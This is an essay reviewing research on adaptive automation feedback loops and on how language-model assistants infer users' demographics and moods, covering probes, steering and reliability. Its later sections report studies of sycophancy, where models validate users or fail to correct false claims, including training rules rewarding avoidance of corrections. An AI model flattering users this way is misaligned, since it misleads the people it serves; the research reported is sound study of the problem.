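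Later work supports the basic finding. *Evaluation of a Psychophysiologically Controlled Adaptive Automation System* (Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues, 2000) showed that people performed better under negative feedback in longer runs too, whether the loop responded to changes in the index or to its level. In Prinzel and colleagues' trial, the adaptive group averaged 69 switches under negative feedback and 51 under positive feedback.

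### A busy machine and a steady person

The number of switches measures the machine's behavior. To tell whether the person was steadier, we need to know how far their state strayed from the target, and the NASA evidence on that is surprisingly weak.

Freeman examined each EEG rhythm from the 1995 experiment separately. An ideal loop would have kept them all fairly level under negative feedback and let them swing under positive feedback. Alpha roughly followed this pattern, but beta and theta didn't. Beta rose as much when negative feedback gave the task to the machine as when positive feedback left it with the person. Freeman suspected this was partly because the loop responded to whether readings were rising or falling, rather than to their level.

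The 2001 trial used the level of the index, but its result was still puzzling. Under negative feedback, the index averaged 8.1 while people steered and 11.8 while the machine did. Under positive feedback, it averaged 12.0 while people steered and 8.1 while the machine did. The difference between modes was about as large under both kinds of feedback, which hardly looks like a loop that steadies people under negative feedback and destabilizes them under positive feedback.

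But these averages can't settle the question, because they mostly reflect how the feedback sorts the readings. Under negative feedback, the machine takes over when the index is high, so high readings will collect in the machine's periods whatever effect steering has on the person. Positive feedback sorts the readings the opposite way.

*Combining electrodermal responses and cardiovascular measures for probing adaptive automation* (Haarmann, Boucsein and Schaefer, 2009) directly measured how far people were from their target. The system changed the turbulence in a professional flight simulator according to the pilot's bodily arousal. In a first study of 18 people, electrical responses in the skin stayed very close to each person's target, except in yoked participants, who flew through someone else's sequence of turbulence. In a second study of 48 people, adding a measure of variation in heart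 rate brought people closer still.

Haarmann's (2007) dissertation, *Der Einsatz psychophysiologischer Variablen bei der adaptiven Automatisierung am Beispiel einer Flugsimulationsaufgabe*, appears to report the same 48-person experiment, but with more mixed results. The system ran on three combinations of skin and heart signals, and only one kept people significantly closer to the target than their yoked partners. Haarmann also judged the loop by the same signals it controlled, so the steadier signals may or may not mean that people felt steadier.

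These results are still the best measured evidence here that a loop can steady a person. They came from recording the person's deviation rather than the machine's activity. A designer who counted only switches might slow the NASA loop down to reduce them, and leave the operator swinging further in each direction.

Whether the steadiness comes from responding to the individual is a separate question. Freeman (2000), in *Biocybernetic Control of Vigilance Task Parameters*, had students watch pairs of lines on a screen for 40 minutes and respond when the lines were slightly longer than usual. Under negative feedback, the lines appeared 60 times a minute when a student's engagement was low, 20 times when it was near baseline and 6 times when it was high. These students detected more of the longer lines at the end than at the start, while those under positive feedback got worse.

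However, the students yoked to the negative-feedback group performed much like that group, even though the sequence of speeds did not depend on their brain activity. In Prinzel and colleagues' joystick task, yoked participants had done clearly worse. Freeman suggests that this sequence may have put people into a useful state regardless of whose EEG had generated it.

The switching may also have affected engagement directly. In a group that saw 60 pairs a minute throughout, the index stayed between 5.7 and 5.9. In the groups whose speed kept changing, it ran between 7 and 9 during the fast periods. If variety raises engagement, a loop can alter the state it is measuring just by making changes.

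### Keeping the machine from flickering

Frequent switching between manual and automated control has drawbacks even when it steadies the person. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, describe how a loop could start switching frequently without any sensor error. High workload triggers the automation, which returns control once the situation calms down. But taking back control adds work, which may be enough to trigger the automation again.

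That account is a conjecture, because their experiment was the one with a fixed schedule, in which six pilots tracked best with 15-second cycles. The pilots also tended to report more time pressure and mental effort with those cycles than with longer ones, though the differences narrowly missed statistical significance. Three of the five who completed the questionnaire said they couldn't perform at their best right after taking back control. The paper's abstract concludes that very short cycles disrupt performance, which matches the pilots' comments better than their tracking scores.

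Prinzel and colleagues describe a follow-up in which nine people also tracked best with 15-second cycles. This time, they rated the workload significantly higher, and the brain response that indicates spare attention was smaller. People seem able to keep up with a machine that switches back and forth rapidly by trying harder, at least for a few minutes.

One remedy is to use separate thresholds for starting and stopping help. Suppose a system starts helping when workload rises above 60 and stops when it falls below 60. Readings of 58, 62, 59 and 63 would make it switch three times. If it instead started at 70 and stopped at 50, the same readings would cause no switches.

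A dead band, a range around the target in which the system makes no adjustment, is different from having separate thresholds for starting and stopping. Freeman's second vigilance experiment had a dead band of 0.2 standard deviations on either side of the person's average. The system made the lines easier or harder to tell apart when the index left that range and restored them as soon as it returned, so each edge was the threshold for both starting and stopping. If the readings followed a bell curve, only about 16% would fall inside the band. The task changed about 300 times in 40 minutes, or once every eight seconds, and reversing the feedback made no significant difference to how often it changed.

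Scallen and colleagues propose a moratorium, a minimum time before a task can switch between the person and the automation again. Rusnock (2013), in *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling and Evaluation of Adaptive Automation*, simulated an operator who monitors reports from uncrewed vehicles for threats, and compared two rules for switching the automation off. Keeping it on for a set time reduced workload more, while switching it off at a workload threshold better preserved the operator's awareness of the situation. Rusnock checked the simulated workload against real people's ratings, but compared the two rules only in simulation.

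Designers can also reduce flicker by averaging the readings over a longer period, but this adds delay. An average over 40 seconds, which Freeman used in 1995, reflects the person's state about 20 seconds earlier. By the arithmetic above, a designer who smooths the signal more should also lower the gain.

People may also carry strain from a hard period into the next easy one. A system would then need to account for past workload, because the same task would affect a rested operator and a strained one differently. In one test, automation handed tasks over so that people went from easy work to hard work and back. The second easy period showed no sign of carry-over that other factors couldn't explain. This gives some support to simple loops that ignore past workload, but the changes in difficulty were obvious to the participants, and subtler changes might have different effects.

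### When the person adapts too

People also correct themselves between the machine's corrections, which the model so far omits. An overloaded operator slows down, skips less important radio calls, or asks a colleague for help. If the person corrects a share $P$ of the gap at each step while the machine corrects $K$, the total gain is $K + P$.

Two controllers that each work well alone can become unstable when both correct the same error. Suppose both act on readings one step old, and each has a gain of 0.6. Either one alone would settle after a few shrinking swings. Together they have a gain of 1.2, which is above the stability limit of 1, so the swings grow. Two people who meet in a corridor and keep stepping aside in the same direction have the same problem. Similarly, the operator and the machine might both shed work during an overload, then both take it back during the lull that follows.

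Sheridan and colleagues found a different failure when they simulated one control loop inside another. The inner loop flew the aircraft to its commanded setting. The outer loop, representing air traffic control, measured the remaining error and continuously sent it to the inner loop as the new command. If the aircraft should move by 1 and has moved by $y$, the command it receives is $1 - y$. The aircraft settles halfway, where $y = 1 - y$, even though each loop works as its designer intended.

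This too is only a simulation, but conflicting controllers have caused a real disaster. Sheridan and colleagues cite the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. The collision-avoidance system advised one crew to descend and the other to climb. But a ground controller told the second crew to descend, which it did, and the aircraft collided.

Over a longer period, people also learn how a system responds to them. Fairclough describes user and machine as locked in a "co-evolutionary spiral," in which the system manages the user's state while being managed by the user's reactions. An operator of the NASA loop who discovered that high engagement brought a rest could learn to produce that signal whenever they wanted one. A gain set correctly in the first week might then be wrong by the tenth.

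People's reactions can reverse the direction of the feedback. Giving someone a joystick usually makes them more engaged, so the NASA team could tell which version of its loop gave positive feedback and which gave negative. This was less clear for the vigilance task. Freeman notes that showing lines faster might raise arousal but worsen performance, and that the terms "positive" and "negative" feedback don't necessarily apply there. In the second experiment, the version Freeman called negative feedback made the lines easier to distinguish when engagement fell. Making them harder to distinguish might not rouse people, because someone who misses the harder signals may not realize that the task has changed.

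The designer chooses only the machine's half of the loop. Suppose a tutoring program offers help whenever a student seems frustrated, which looks like negative feedback. If the student finds the offers humiliating, each one increases the frustration and triggers another offer. The same rule then amplifies the frustration it was meant to reduce. This could also happen in a conversation with a chatbot.

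Fairclough recommends that systems intervene conservatively and let people experience a negative state before responding to it. Frustration can motivate a learner, and anxiety or tiredness can warn an operator that something is wrong. Waiting also makes the loop more stable, because the person's own correction has time to work before the machine adds another.

### When amplification is useful

Fairclough argues that positive feedback can be useful, at least in learning and games. Keeping an operator within a comfortable range makes sense when a mistake could kill someone, but a learner or player may benefit if the system aims for a higher level of engagement as they become more absorbed.

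Fairclough also suggests alternating between periods of positive feedback, which would stretch the person and help them acquire a skill, and periods of negative feedback, which would let them consolidate it and recover from the stress. This is a design argument, not a tested result. The NASA experiments don't refute it, because they measured how accurately people steered over a few minutes, not what they learned.

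The argument is plausible for rises in engagement, but positive feedback amplifies discouragement as readily as enthusiasm. In NASA's reversed loop, people whose attention drifted lost use of the joystick, and a tutor built the same way would give a bored student ever duller work. Amplifying enthusiasm also needs a limit, because problems that get 20% harder at each step are about six times as hard after ten steps. A learner probably needs a mixed rule that builds on rises in engagement up to a ceiling and corrects falls.

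## What do language-model assistants infer about their users, and how often are they right?

A tutor that builds on enthusiasm and corrects discouragement has to tell the two apart. NASA's and Honeywell's systems relied on sensors on the scalp and body. A chatbot can usually infer a user's state only from what the user writes and how they write it.

A language model's activations can encode inferences about its user, correct or incorrect. The model can be right about a lasting trait, such as age, and wrong about how the same person feels today. Researchers can detect these inferences by examining the network, but they need facts about real people to check whether the inferences are correct.

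### Reading a guess out of the network

Researchers usually detect a model's inferences about users with linear probes, like those behind Chen and colleagues' dashboard. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) used them on four open models: Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and the much smaller OLMo2-1B.

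The researchers first wrote 2,500 short messages in which an imaginary user states whether they are a man or a woman, Black or White, and rich or poor. Each message also mentions somebody with different attributes, as in "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich." A probe that only reacted to the word "rich" would wrongly classify this user as rich.

They ran every message through each model and saved the activations at the end of the message, after each layer of the network. In GPT-OSS, that is a list of 2,880 numbers per layer. For each attribute and layer, they then fitted a logistic regression, which turns the list of numbers $h$ into a probability:

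$$P(\text{woman}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. Fitting adjusts both until the probability is high for messages from women and low for messages from men. For example, suppose a network had only two activations and fitting gave $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$. A message with activations (1.5, 1) would score $2 \times 1.5 - 1 = 2$, a probability of 0.88. A message with activations (0.5, 2) would score −1, a probability of 0.27. The probe only weights and adds the activations, so if it can recover the user's gender, that information must be in the activations in a fairly accessible form.

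Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested the probes on messages they had not used for fitting. They measured the AUC, which for gender is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen woman's message above a randomly chosen man's, so guessing would give 0.5. The probes scored above 0.98 for all three attributes in the three larger models and above 0.92 in OLMo2-1B.

That is unsurprising, because each user had just stated the answer. The same probes were then applied, without refitting, to messages that gave only a name or a job. In Magistral, the gender probe separated common male and female first names with an AUC of 0.989. Across 50 occupations, the gender reading rose with women's actual share of the workforce in each job, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.87 in the three larger models. The class reading followed hourly wages less closely, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.70.

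Garg objected that a classifier could do as well as the dashboard's probes from the words alone. That objection is weaker here because these probes learned only from explicit statements such as "I'm a woman," so nothing in their training connected nurses with women. The connection must come from the language model, which probably learned it from its training text. In OLMo's public training data, the share of women among the people described in each occupation correlates at about 0.80 with the gender the model infers.

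Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also added the probe's direction to a model's activations while it was writing. Adding the race direction changed the model's guess about the user's parents' country of origin from Nigeria to France, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. So the model uses this information, at least when someone asks it to guess.

It is less clear whether a probe detects the model's conclusion about the user or only an association with the user's words. In a talk, Viegas (2024), who worked on the dashboard, illustrated the problem with the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" A probe classifies this user as wealthy, but it might be responding only to the phrase's association with wealth. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes still worked on messages that also described other people, such as one in which a pregnant woman describes a poor Black man giving up his seat for her. This rules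 out the possibility that the probes mix up the user with other people in the text, but they might still be reacting to whatever the user says about themselves.

### Right about the group, wrong about the person

Comparing a model's guesses with census and labor statistics shows that it has learned who usually has a certain name or job, but not how often it is right about its users. Suppose that 90% of the people in some occupation are women. A model that assumes they are all women will be right nine times in ten, but all its mistakes will be about men, and it will misread the same men whenever they mention their job.

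In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested guesses about real people using PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and people who had also filled in a survey about themselves. They trained a language model, which they call a decoder, to answer questions about another model's activations, instead of using a linear probe.

They also measured what the chatbot's model, Llama 3.1 8B, had assumed about each user. They ended each conversation with an indirect request, such as asking it to write the user's obituary, and recorded the gender it chose. They call this choice the model's revealed belief.

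The decoder matched the model's revealed belief about the user's gender more often (73% of the time) than it matched the user's real gender (61%). Asking the model outright gave the real gender 56% of the time. The clues in these conversations were much subtler than those in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's messages, which probably explains most of the gap between 61% and the near-perfect scores in their study.

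A model may also have a default that has little to do with the user. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama models for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. They found requests without a heavy bias only for gender, and found none for the larger Llama model.

### When the user has already said otherwise

A model should be able to do better when users state who they are. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested this with 14,000 artificial conversations and three open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In each conversation, the user introduces themselves, with or without stating an attribute such as gender or race, and then asks six questions about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The topics are either neutral or stereotypical of some group. For instance, a user might say he is a man and then ask about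 clothing design.

When users didn't state their identity, stereotypical topics had a large effect on how the models classified them. By the end of conversations about stereotypically Asian topics, such as miso soup, a probe on Gemma classified 98.8% of users as Asian, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that the models should have stayed neutral. That is statistically debatable, because six such questions in a row are some evidence about a person, and a probe that must pick one answer doesn't measure the model's confidence. It would be more worrying if a single mention of miso soup had the same effect.

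Errors are harder to excuse when users have stated their identity, since a man's interest in clothing design is then no longer evidence about his gender. Stating it did help, but often not enough. The probe on Gemma chose the stereotyped group more often than the stated one for white users who asked about topics associated with another group, for non-binary users, and for anyone with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. In these cases, it chose the stereotyped group 56–74% of the time and the stated group 24–39%. Llama was more robust overall, but still assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations.

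With neutral topics, the probe recovered what users had said about themselves more than 90% of the time throughout the conversation, so Llama hadn't simply lost that information. The stereotypes seem to have competed with the stated fact.

Users would struggle to discover these inferences by asking about them. When users who had not stated their identity asked directly, for example "What is my race?", no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of its answers, even when the probes showed a strong effect. The guess can still influence other answers, such as a story about a festival from the user's culture.

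These conversations are more stereotypical than most real ones, and the models are small and date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants. They do show that a user's plain statement doesn't always override a model's guess.

### How quickly a guess changes

In a feedback loop, an outdated guess about the user has the same effect as a delayed measurement. A small, informal experiment on Llama 3.2 3B tested how long an outdated guess lasts. The experimenter generated conversations in which a user from one age group is replaced after two messages by a user from another, with four conversations for each of the 12 possible switches, and used a probe to track the model's estimate of the user's age.

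The probe's reading of the user changed almost at once when a new user announced the switch, such as a mother taking over from her child. Without an announcement, the change took up to two turns on average, where a turn is one message and its reply. The delay depended on who took over, and the probe recognized adolescents immediately.

A two-turn delay is short, but it can still make a feedback loop oscillate if the loop reacts strongly. People rarely swap places at the keyboard, but a user's mood can change just as abruptly. A student who has finally understood a proof might get two more replies meant for someone who is frustrated.

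The experiment tested only age, so it can't show whether a model revises its guess about a user's mood as quickly. Its probes were also trained on conversations written by another language model, so they are open to Garg's objection. A guess saved to the service's memory could last much longer than two turns.

### What users were thinking

To check whether an assistant has correctly inferred a user's passing state, researchers need some record of what the user was thinking at the time. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected such records from 1,058 people who used a chatbot for everyday tasks of their own choosing. Participants noted their reasons for sending messages and their reactions to the replies as they went, and the chatbot never received these notes. The full paper reports 2,155 conversations and 10,174 notes, while the conference abstract gives slightly higher totals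 of 2,206 and 10,556.

Jin and colleagues then had three of the strongest models of the time, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, infer the notes from the conversations. For reactions, the models could also see the user's next message, if there was one. Another language model scored each inference from 1 (no meaningful overlap with the note) to 5 (the same meaning). A score of 2 meant a vague connection, and 3 meant that the inference captured part of the note but missed its core. The average was 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions.

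The models sometimes underestimated and sometimes overestimated how satisfied users were. One user asked for a quick meal to prepare before the gym, got a suggestion that involved a microwave, and replied that they didn't have one. GPT-5.4 inferred that the user was partly dissatisfied, but the user's note praised the answer as detailed and well organized. Another user asked for a three-day workout plan, got one with pages of extra advice on diet and recovery, and then asked for a five-day meal plan. Gemini inferred that this user was satisfied, but the user's note complained that they had never asked for tips or nutrition.

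Users often keep complaints like that to themselves. Jin and colleagues found about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the notes but only 450 in the messages from the same conversations. One user learning the piano privately objected to the number of bullet points in a reply, then sent a message that didn't mention them. An assistant that judges its replies by the user's next message will miss many of these complaints.

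The scores may make the models look worse than they are, because a message can have several reasons behind it and a model can score low for naming a different one from the note. One user, who was planning a schedule, mentioned that people at home kept interrupting to ask for favors. Claude inferred that the user wanted advice on handling the interruptions. This scored 1 because the note said that the user felt close to a solution and had remembered another obstacle. Both explanations could be true, and an assistant that acted on Claude's reading would probably have helped.

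### Human readers misjudge writers too

The models' scores would be easier to interpret next to those of human readers, who also make mistakes. In *Understanding Annotator Perception*, Yeo and Jaidka compared writers' reports of their own states with readers' guesses, using 1,400 reviews of expensive purchases. The writers had rated their own emotions, their view of what had happened, and what they intended to do next. Two readers then tried to infer these ratings from each review.

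Readers' ratings agreed at most moderately with the writers' own. Readers were fairly accurate about how pleasant and fair the experience had seemed to the writer, and least accurate about how far the writer held circumstances responsible. For intentions such as buying again, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.47, so the readers' ratings accounted for about 22% of the variation in the writers'.

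This is a problem for AI because, as Yeo and Jaidka point out, developers often train models on readers' labels and assume these labels match what the writers felt. A model could reproduce the labels perfectly and still be wrong about the writers. In their experiments, models predicted writers' emotions and intentions 6–11% less accurately when they relied on readers' ratings instead of the writers' own.

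### What a self-report can settle

Whether a person's own account is the right standard depends on what the model has inferred. For gender identity, that account is decisive, so the guesses that persisted in Neplenbroek and colleagues' experiment were errors. For age, an official document is usually decisive but the person's word is not, because a 15-year-old can claim to be 18. For knowledge, a test is better than the person's word, since a student may mistakenly believe that they understand induction.

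A recording can sometimes show what a person believed. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz used six dialogues in which one person searched for colored boxes while another directed them over an audio link. Two annotators watched video from the searcher's head-mounted camera and noted what each speaker believed and was trying to do. The researchers compared these notes with what language models inferred from the transcripts alone.

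OpenAI's o3-mini averaged slightly more than one discrepancy per utterance. About half of these were beliefs or goals that the video record neither confirmed nor contradicted, so the model often attributed mental states without good evidence. The video could show which room the searcher was in, but the annotators still had to infer the speakers' goals.

Video can't show exactly how annoyed someone was, so researchers have to rely on the person's own report, which has the problems of interruption and memory that Fairclough described. Jin and colleagues add that people who know they will have to explain their thoughts may form clearer opinions than they otherwise would. People also can't report what they haven't noticed about themselves.

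Access to the notes in *ThoughtTrace* helped the three models predict each user's next message, raising the average similarity between their predictions and the real messages from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100. That test used only the more informative notes, so the average note probably helps less.

Even an honest and accurate report covers only how the person felt about a reply when they read it. About 72% of the reactions were straightforwardly positive, but people can be delighted with a wrong answer. To find out whether a reply served someone's reflective goals, researchers would have to ask again after the person had seen the results.

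### Does the same message get the same reading twice?

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what the researcher wants to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid. A scale that gives a different weight each time the same person steps on it is unreliable, so any single reading is of little use.

*Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026) tested only the reliability of models' ratings, which can be measured without knowing the person's true state. Three models rated 552 segments from 15 call-center conversations on 213 metrics, including measures of emotion, engagement and intention. Each model rated the same recording and transcript four times.

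They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It compares how much ratings differ between segments ($MS_B$) with how much they differ when the same model rates the same segment again ($MS_W$). For one rating out of $k$ repetitions, the formula is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (k-1)\,MS_W}$$

With $k = 4$ and invented values of $MS_B = 10$ and $MS_W = 1$, the ICC for a single rating is 9/13, or about 0.69. The ICC for the average of all four ratings is $(MS_B - MS_W)/MS_B$, or 0.90. Krzemińska and colleagues call an ICC of 0.9 or higher excellent, so in the same data the average can have excellent reliability while a single rating has only moderate reliability. An assistant that adapts after every message usually relies on a single rating.

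Only 31 of the 213 metrics, or 14.6%, had excellent single-reading reliability in all three models. The averages for different kinds of metric varied widely:

| Kind of metric | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Engagement | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Intention | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Personalization | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Emotion was the weakest of these in both Gemini models, and the newer version was no better at it, though it was much better at engagement. Later models may be more consistent, but a developer can't assume that an update improves every reading. Because the model is also what measures users' moods, an apparent change in mood after an update may come from the new model.

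Under the standard theory of measurement, a metric's correlation with the true value can't exceed the square root of its reliability, so a metric with an ICC of 0.45 could reach a correlation of 0.67 at best. But the ICC also depends on the calls being rated. If most callers were calm throughout, small differences between repeated ratings would produce a low ICC, and the same metric might do better on more emotional calls.

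The study's results show that high reliability doesn't guarantee validity. Of the 31 metrics with excellent reliability in all three models, only 9 had nearly the same values in every pair of models. When two models consistently give different values for the same segment, at least one must be wrong.

In a closed loop, an unreliable reading can trigger an adaptation when nothing about the user has changed. Averaging several readings of the same message would help, and unlike averaging a longer stretch of EEG, it wouldn't rely on older data. But it would take more computation and can't remove an error that the model makes every time.

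### Who bears the errors of age prediction?

A deployed assistant has to act on its guesses, so its mistakes have consequences. OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*, the signals include the times of day a person uses the service, the age of the account and the age the user gave at sign-up. If the system flags a user as a minor, it blocks content such as graphic violence, sexual roleplay and depictions of self-harm.

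TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version because the system wrongly flagged them as minors. They can get out by verifying their age, but this may mean giving an outside company a selfie video or official ID. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that predictions can change over time, so the system can also wrongly flag someone who has already used the adult version. If it wrongly flagged even 1% of adults, that would be a million people for every 100 million adult users.

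When the system mistakes a teenager for an adult, the teenager goes without the protections. The company is much less likely to hear about this error than about an adult wrongly placed in the teen version, because the teenager may be happy with the adult version and have no reason to complain. A company that adjusted its system only in response to complaints would therefore tend to flag fewer people as teenagers and miss more of the actual teenagers.

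Detecting distress involves similar errors, but nobody can check distress against a document. An assistant might mistakenly give a crisis line number to a novelist working on a sad scene. It might also fail to notice that a person is in danger and give an ordinary answer, and that person may be in no position to report the mistake. Few conversations involve severe distress, so even an accurate detector would produce many false alarms, as it would with overloaded operators.

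As with Honeywell's repeated messages, how much a false alarm matters depends on the response. Asking the novelist whether they are all right takes a few seconds and gives the assistant better evidence than its first guess, while restricting their account or alerting someone else could do real harm.

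## How does the assistant's picture of the user change its answers?

An assistant's guess about a user can help or harm only if it changes an answer. A model's activations might encode that a student is frustrated, yet the model might give the same reply it would give anyone else. To show that a guess affects the answer, researchers have to change what the model receives or encodes about the user, keep everything else the same, and see whether the reply changes. A correlation between guesses and replies isn't enough, because something else in the conversation may cause both.

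### Following a hint through the network

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, traced how demographic hints change a model's answers. They had GPT-4o write matched five-turn conversations on the same topics. In one version, the user hinted at their race, gender or age, for example by mentioning a cultural festival or using teenage slang. In the other, neutral remarks replaced the hints. Every conversation ended with the same request for five movie recommendations.

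Hints that the user was Black or a child significantly changed the recommendations in all five models, while hints that the user was White did so in none. The hints must have caused the changes, because the conversations otherwise matched. When a user mentions Kwanzaa, a model may recommend related movies because it has inferred that the user is Black, or simply because it is continuing the topic. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two explanations.

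They then compared the models' activations in the two versions of each conversation. Where the hints had a clear effect, a larger difference in activations usually went with a larger change in recommendations, with a correlation as high as 0.87. To test whether the difference was producing the change, they tried removing it. They averaged the differences for one attribute to get a direction $v$ of length 1, then altered the activations $h$ while the model was writing:

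$$h' = h - \alpha\,(v \cdot h)\,v$$

Suppose a network had only two activations, with $v = (1, 0)$ and $h = (3, 4)$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives (0, 4), which removes the signal exactly. Setting $\alpha = 5$ gives (−12, 4), which reverses the signal and makes it four times as large.

At $\alpha = 5$, the share of recommendations associated with the hinted race fell by 9 to 13 percentage points in Qwen3-8B. Altering a random direction had almost no effect, so the drop is good evidence that the signal influences the answer. But the effect grew with $\alpha$, so removing the signal exactly would lower the share by less.

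The intervention also worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics. It moved Qwen's recommendations 2.5 to 9.2 times as far from the stereotyped ones as that instruction did. In another model, Mistral, the instruction sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped.

Removing one attribute without affecting others was harder. In Mistral, removing the gender signal cut gender-associated recommendations by 17 points and left race-associated ones almost unchanged, but in one test on Qwen, race-associated and age-associated recommendations fell together. Such side effects matter because some adaptation is useful. Yan and colleagues point out that a child may benefit from age-appropriate recommendations, and that suppressing the age signal could remove these along with the stereotypes.

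### Asking a model what it assumes

When an assistant recommends movies, it relies mostly on guesses about the user's lasting traits. A guess about what the user wants from the conversation is closer to a guess about their current state. Such guesses may help explain sycophancy, which is agreeing with or validating a user when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied such guesses by having the model describe its three most likely "mental models" of the user, with a probability for each, before replying. They call these descriptions verbalized assumptions. When one person asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved-parking signs at supermarkets, GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5 that the person was annoyed by the reserved spaces, 0.3 that they wanted reassurance,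 and 0.2 that they resented rules.

They collected assumptions about 500 messages from each of six datasets. Three of these contained personal advice questions or conflicts, including Reddit posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. The word "validation" appeared in about 26% of the assumptions for these three datasets, compared with 2% for ordinary chatbot use. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase for the three datasets, appearing in 12–16% of responses. For the Reddit posts, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's responses and 27% of Gemini's.

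In a second version, the models scored each user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, such as how much the user was seeking emotional support or information. On the Reddit posts, the average score was 0.73 for seeking validation and 0.76 for seeking information and guidance. On the general advice questions, the averages were 0.62 and 0.83. The models seem to have assumed that many users wanted both, which complicates the idea that they mistake requests for information for requests for comfort.

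The assumptions a model states might also have little to do with how it normally writes its replies. Asking a model for the scores sometimes made its next reply more sycophantic, so the question can change the behavior under study. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to predict the scores from the activations of two Llama models. To check the probes, they added instructions such as "Assume the user is seeking emotional support" to some messages, and nearly all the readings moved in the expected direction.

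They then steered the models as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had, adding a probe's direction to the activations to strengthen an assumption or subtracting it to weaken one. They rated the replies from 1 to 5 on three kinds of sycophancy: emotional validation, indirectness, and accepting the user's framing of the problem.

Weakening assumptions such as "the user wants emotional support" generally made replies less validating and more direct. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help also made replies less validating, and slightly more likely to challenge the user's framing.

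Steering one dimension, the assumption that the user was seeking objectivity, had the opposite of the predicted effect. The researchers had expected a model to become less sycophantic when they strengthened this assumption, but its replies became more indirect, perhaps because trying to be objective discourages a model from taking a position. The same steering also tended to make models more willing to go along with users' factual mistakes. A developer who tries to reduce flattery this way might just get vaguer answers.

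Because steering intervenes on these directions, it shows that they affect the replies. But Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a direction that predicts "seeking emotional support" might partly encode an emotional writing style rather than an assumption about the user.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement users would want. The validation scale counts ordinary sympathy, such as "I am sorry to hear this," so a lower score may mean a colder reply rather than a more honest one. Accepting the user's framing is closer to failing to correct someone, and it changed only a little. Steering also had a limited effect on whether models corrected false beliefs about cancer. It lowered the general quality of replies by about 10% at most on an automatic measure, while steering with probes trained directly on sycophancy lowered quality by more than 50% in the worst case.

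### What people expect from an AI

Cheng and colleagues suggest that models make these assumptions because they learn from conversations between people. To test part of this explanation, they showed paid participants questions phrased to invite reassurance, such as whether a worrying headache was probably nothing. One group judged what kind of support the asker was seeking, with no mention of AI. Another group imagined asking an AI the same question and said what they would expect.

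The first group chose reassurance or emotional support 94% of the time, compared with 58% for the group imagining an AI. On the Reddit posts, the figures were 68% and 54%. People therefore expect more objective information from an AI than from another person.

The two groups answered slightly different questions, which may account for some of the gap, since a person can want comfort without expecting a machine to provide it. But in a follow-up, both groups judged the writer's intentions, and people again thought that writers more often wanted information and practical help when the message was to an AI.

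Most participants expected some form of support in reply to these messages, even when they imagined an AI, so an assistant that always assumed users wanted only facts would often be wrong. The study didn't train a model on different conversations, so it can't show that the assumptions come from human conversation.

### Does training reward agreement?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, examined three possible sources of pressure to agree: people's choices between replies, the rules that automated judges use in training, and information about the user. They stress that agreement is often appropriate, since a user who makes a valid claim should be told so, and someone describing a painful experience may deserve acknowledgement. They therefore labeled whether each claim was valid and counted only inappropriate agreement,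 meaning replies that fail to challenge a claim that needs correction.

Developers often train models on people's choices between two replies, so if people generally preferred flattery, models would learn to flatter. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from the public, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries.

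People often preferred agreement most when it was appropriate, such as when the user had made a valid factual claim. The datasets differed sharply on invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, where people favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but slightly disfavored it in Community Alignment. The researchers didn't train a model on these choices, so the comparison doesn't show how much sycophancy each dataset would produce. They note that rewarding many appropriate agreements could still make a model more agreeable in general.

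In one training experiment, a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, learned to earn higher grades from a language model that judged replies under written rules. Each set of rules emphasized values such as supportiveness and social harmony, or their opposites. One set rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

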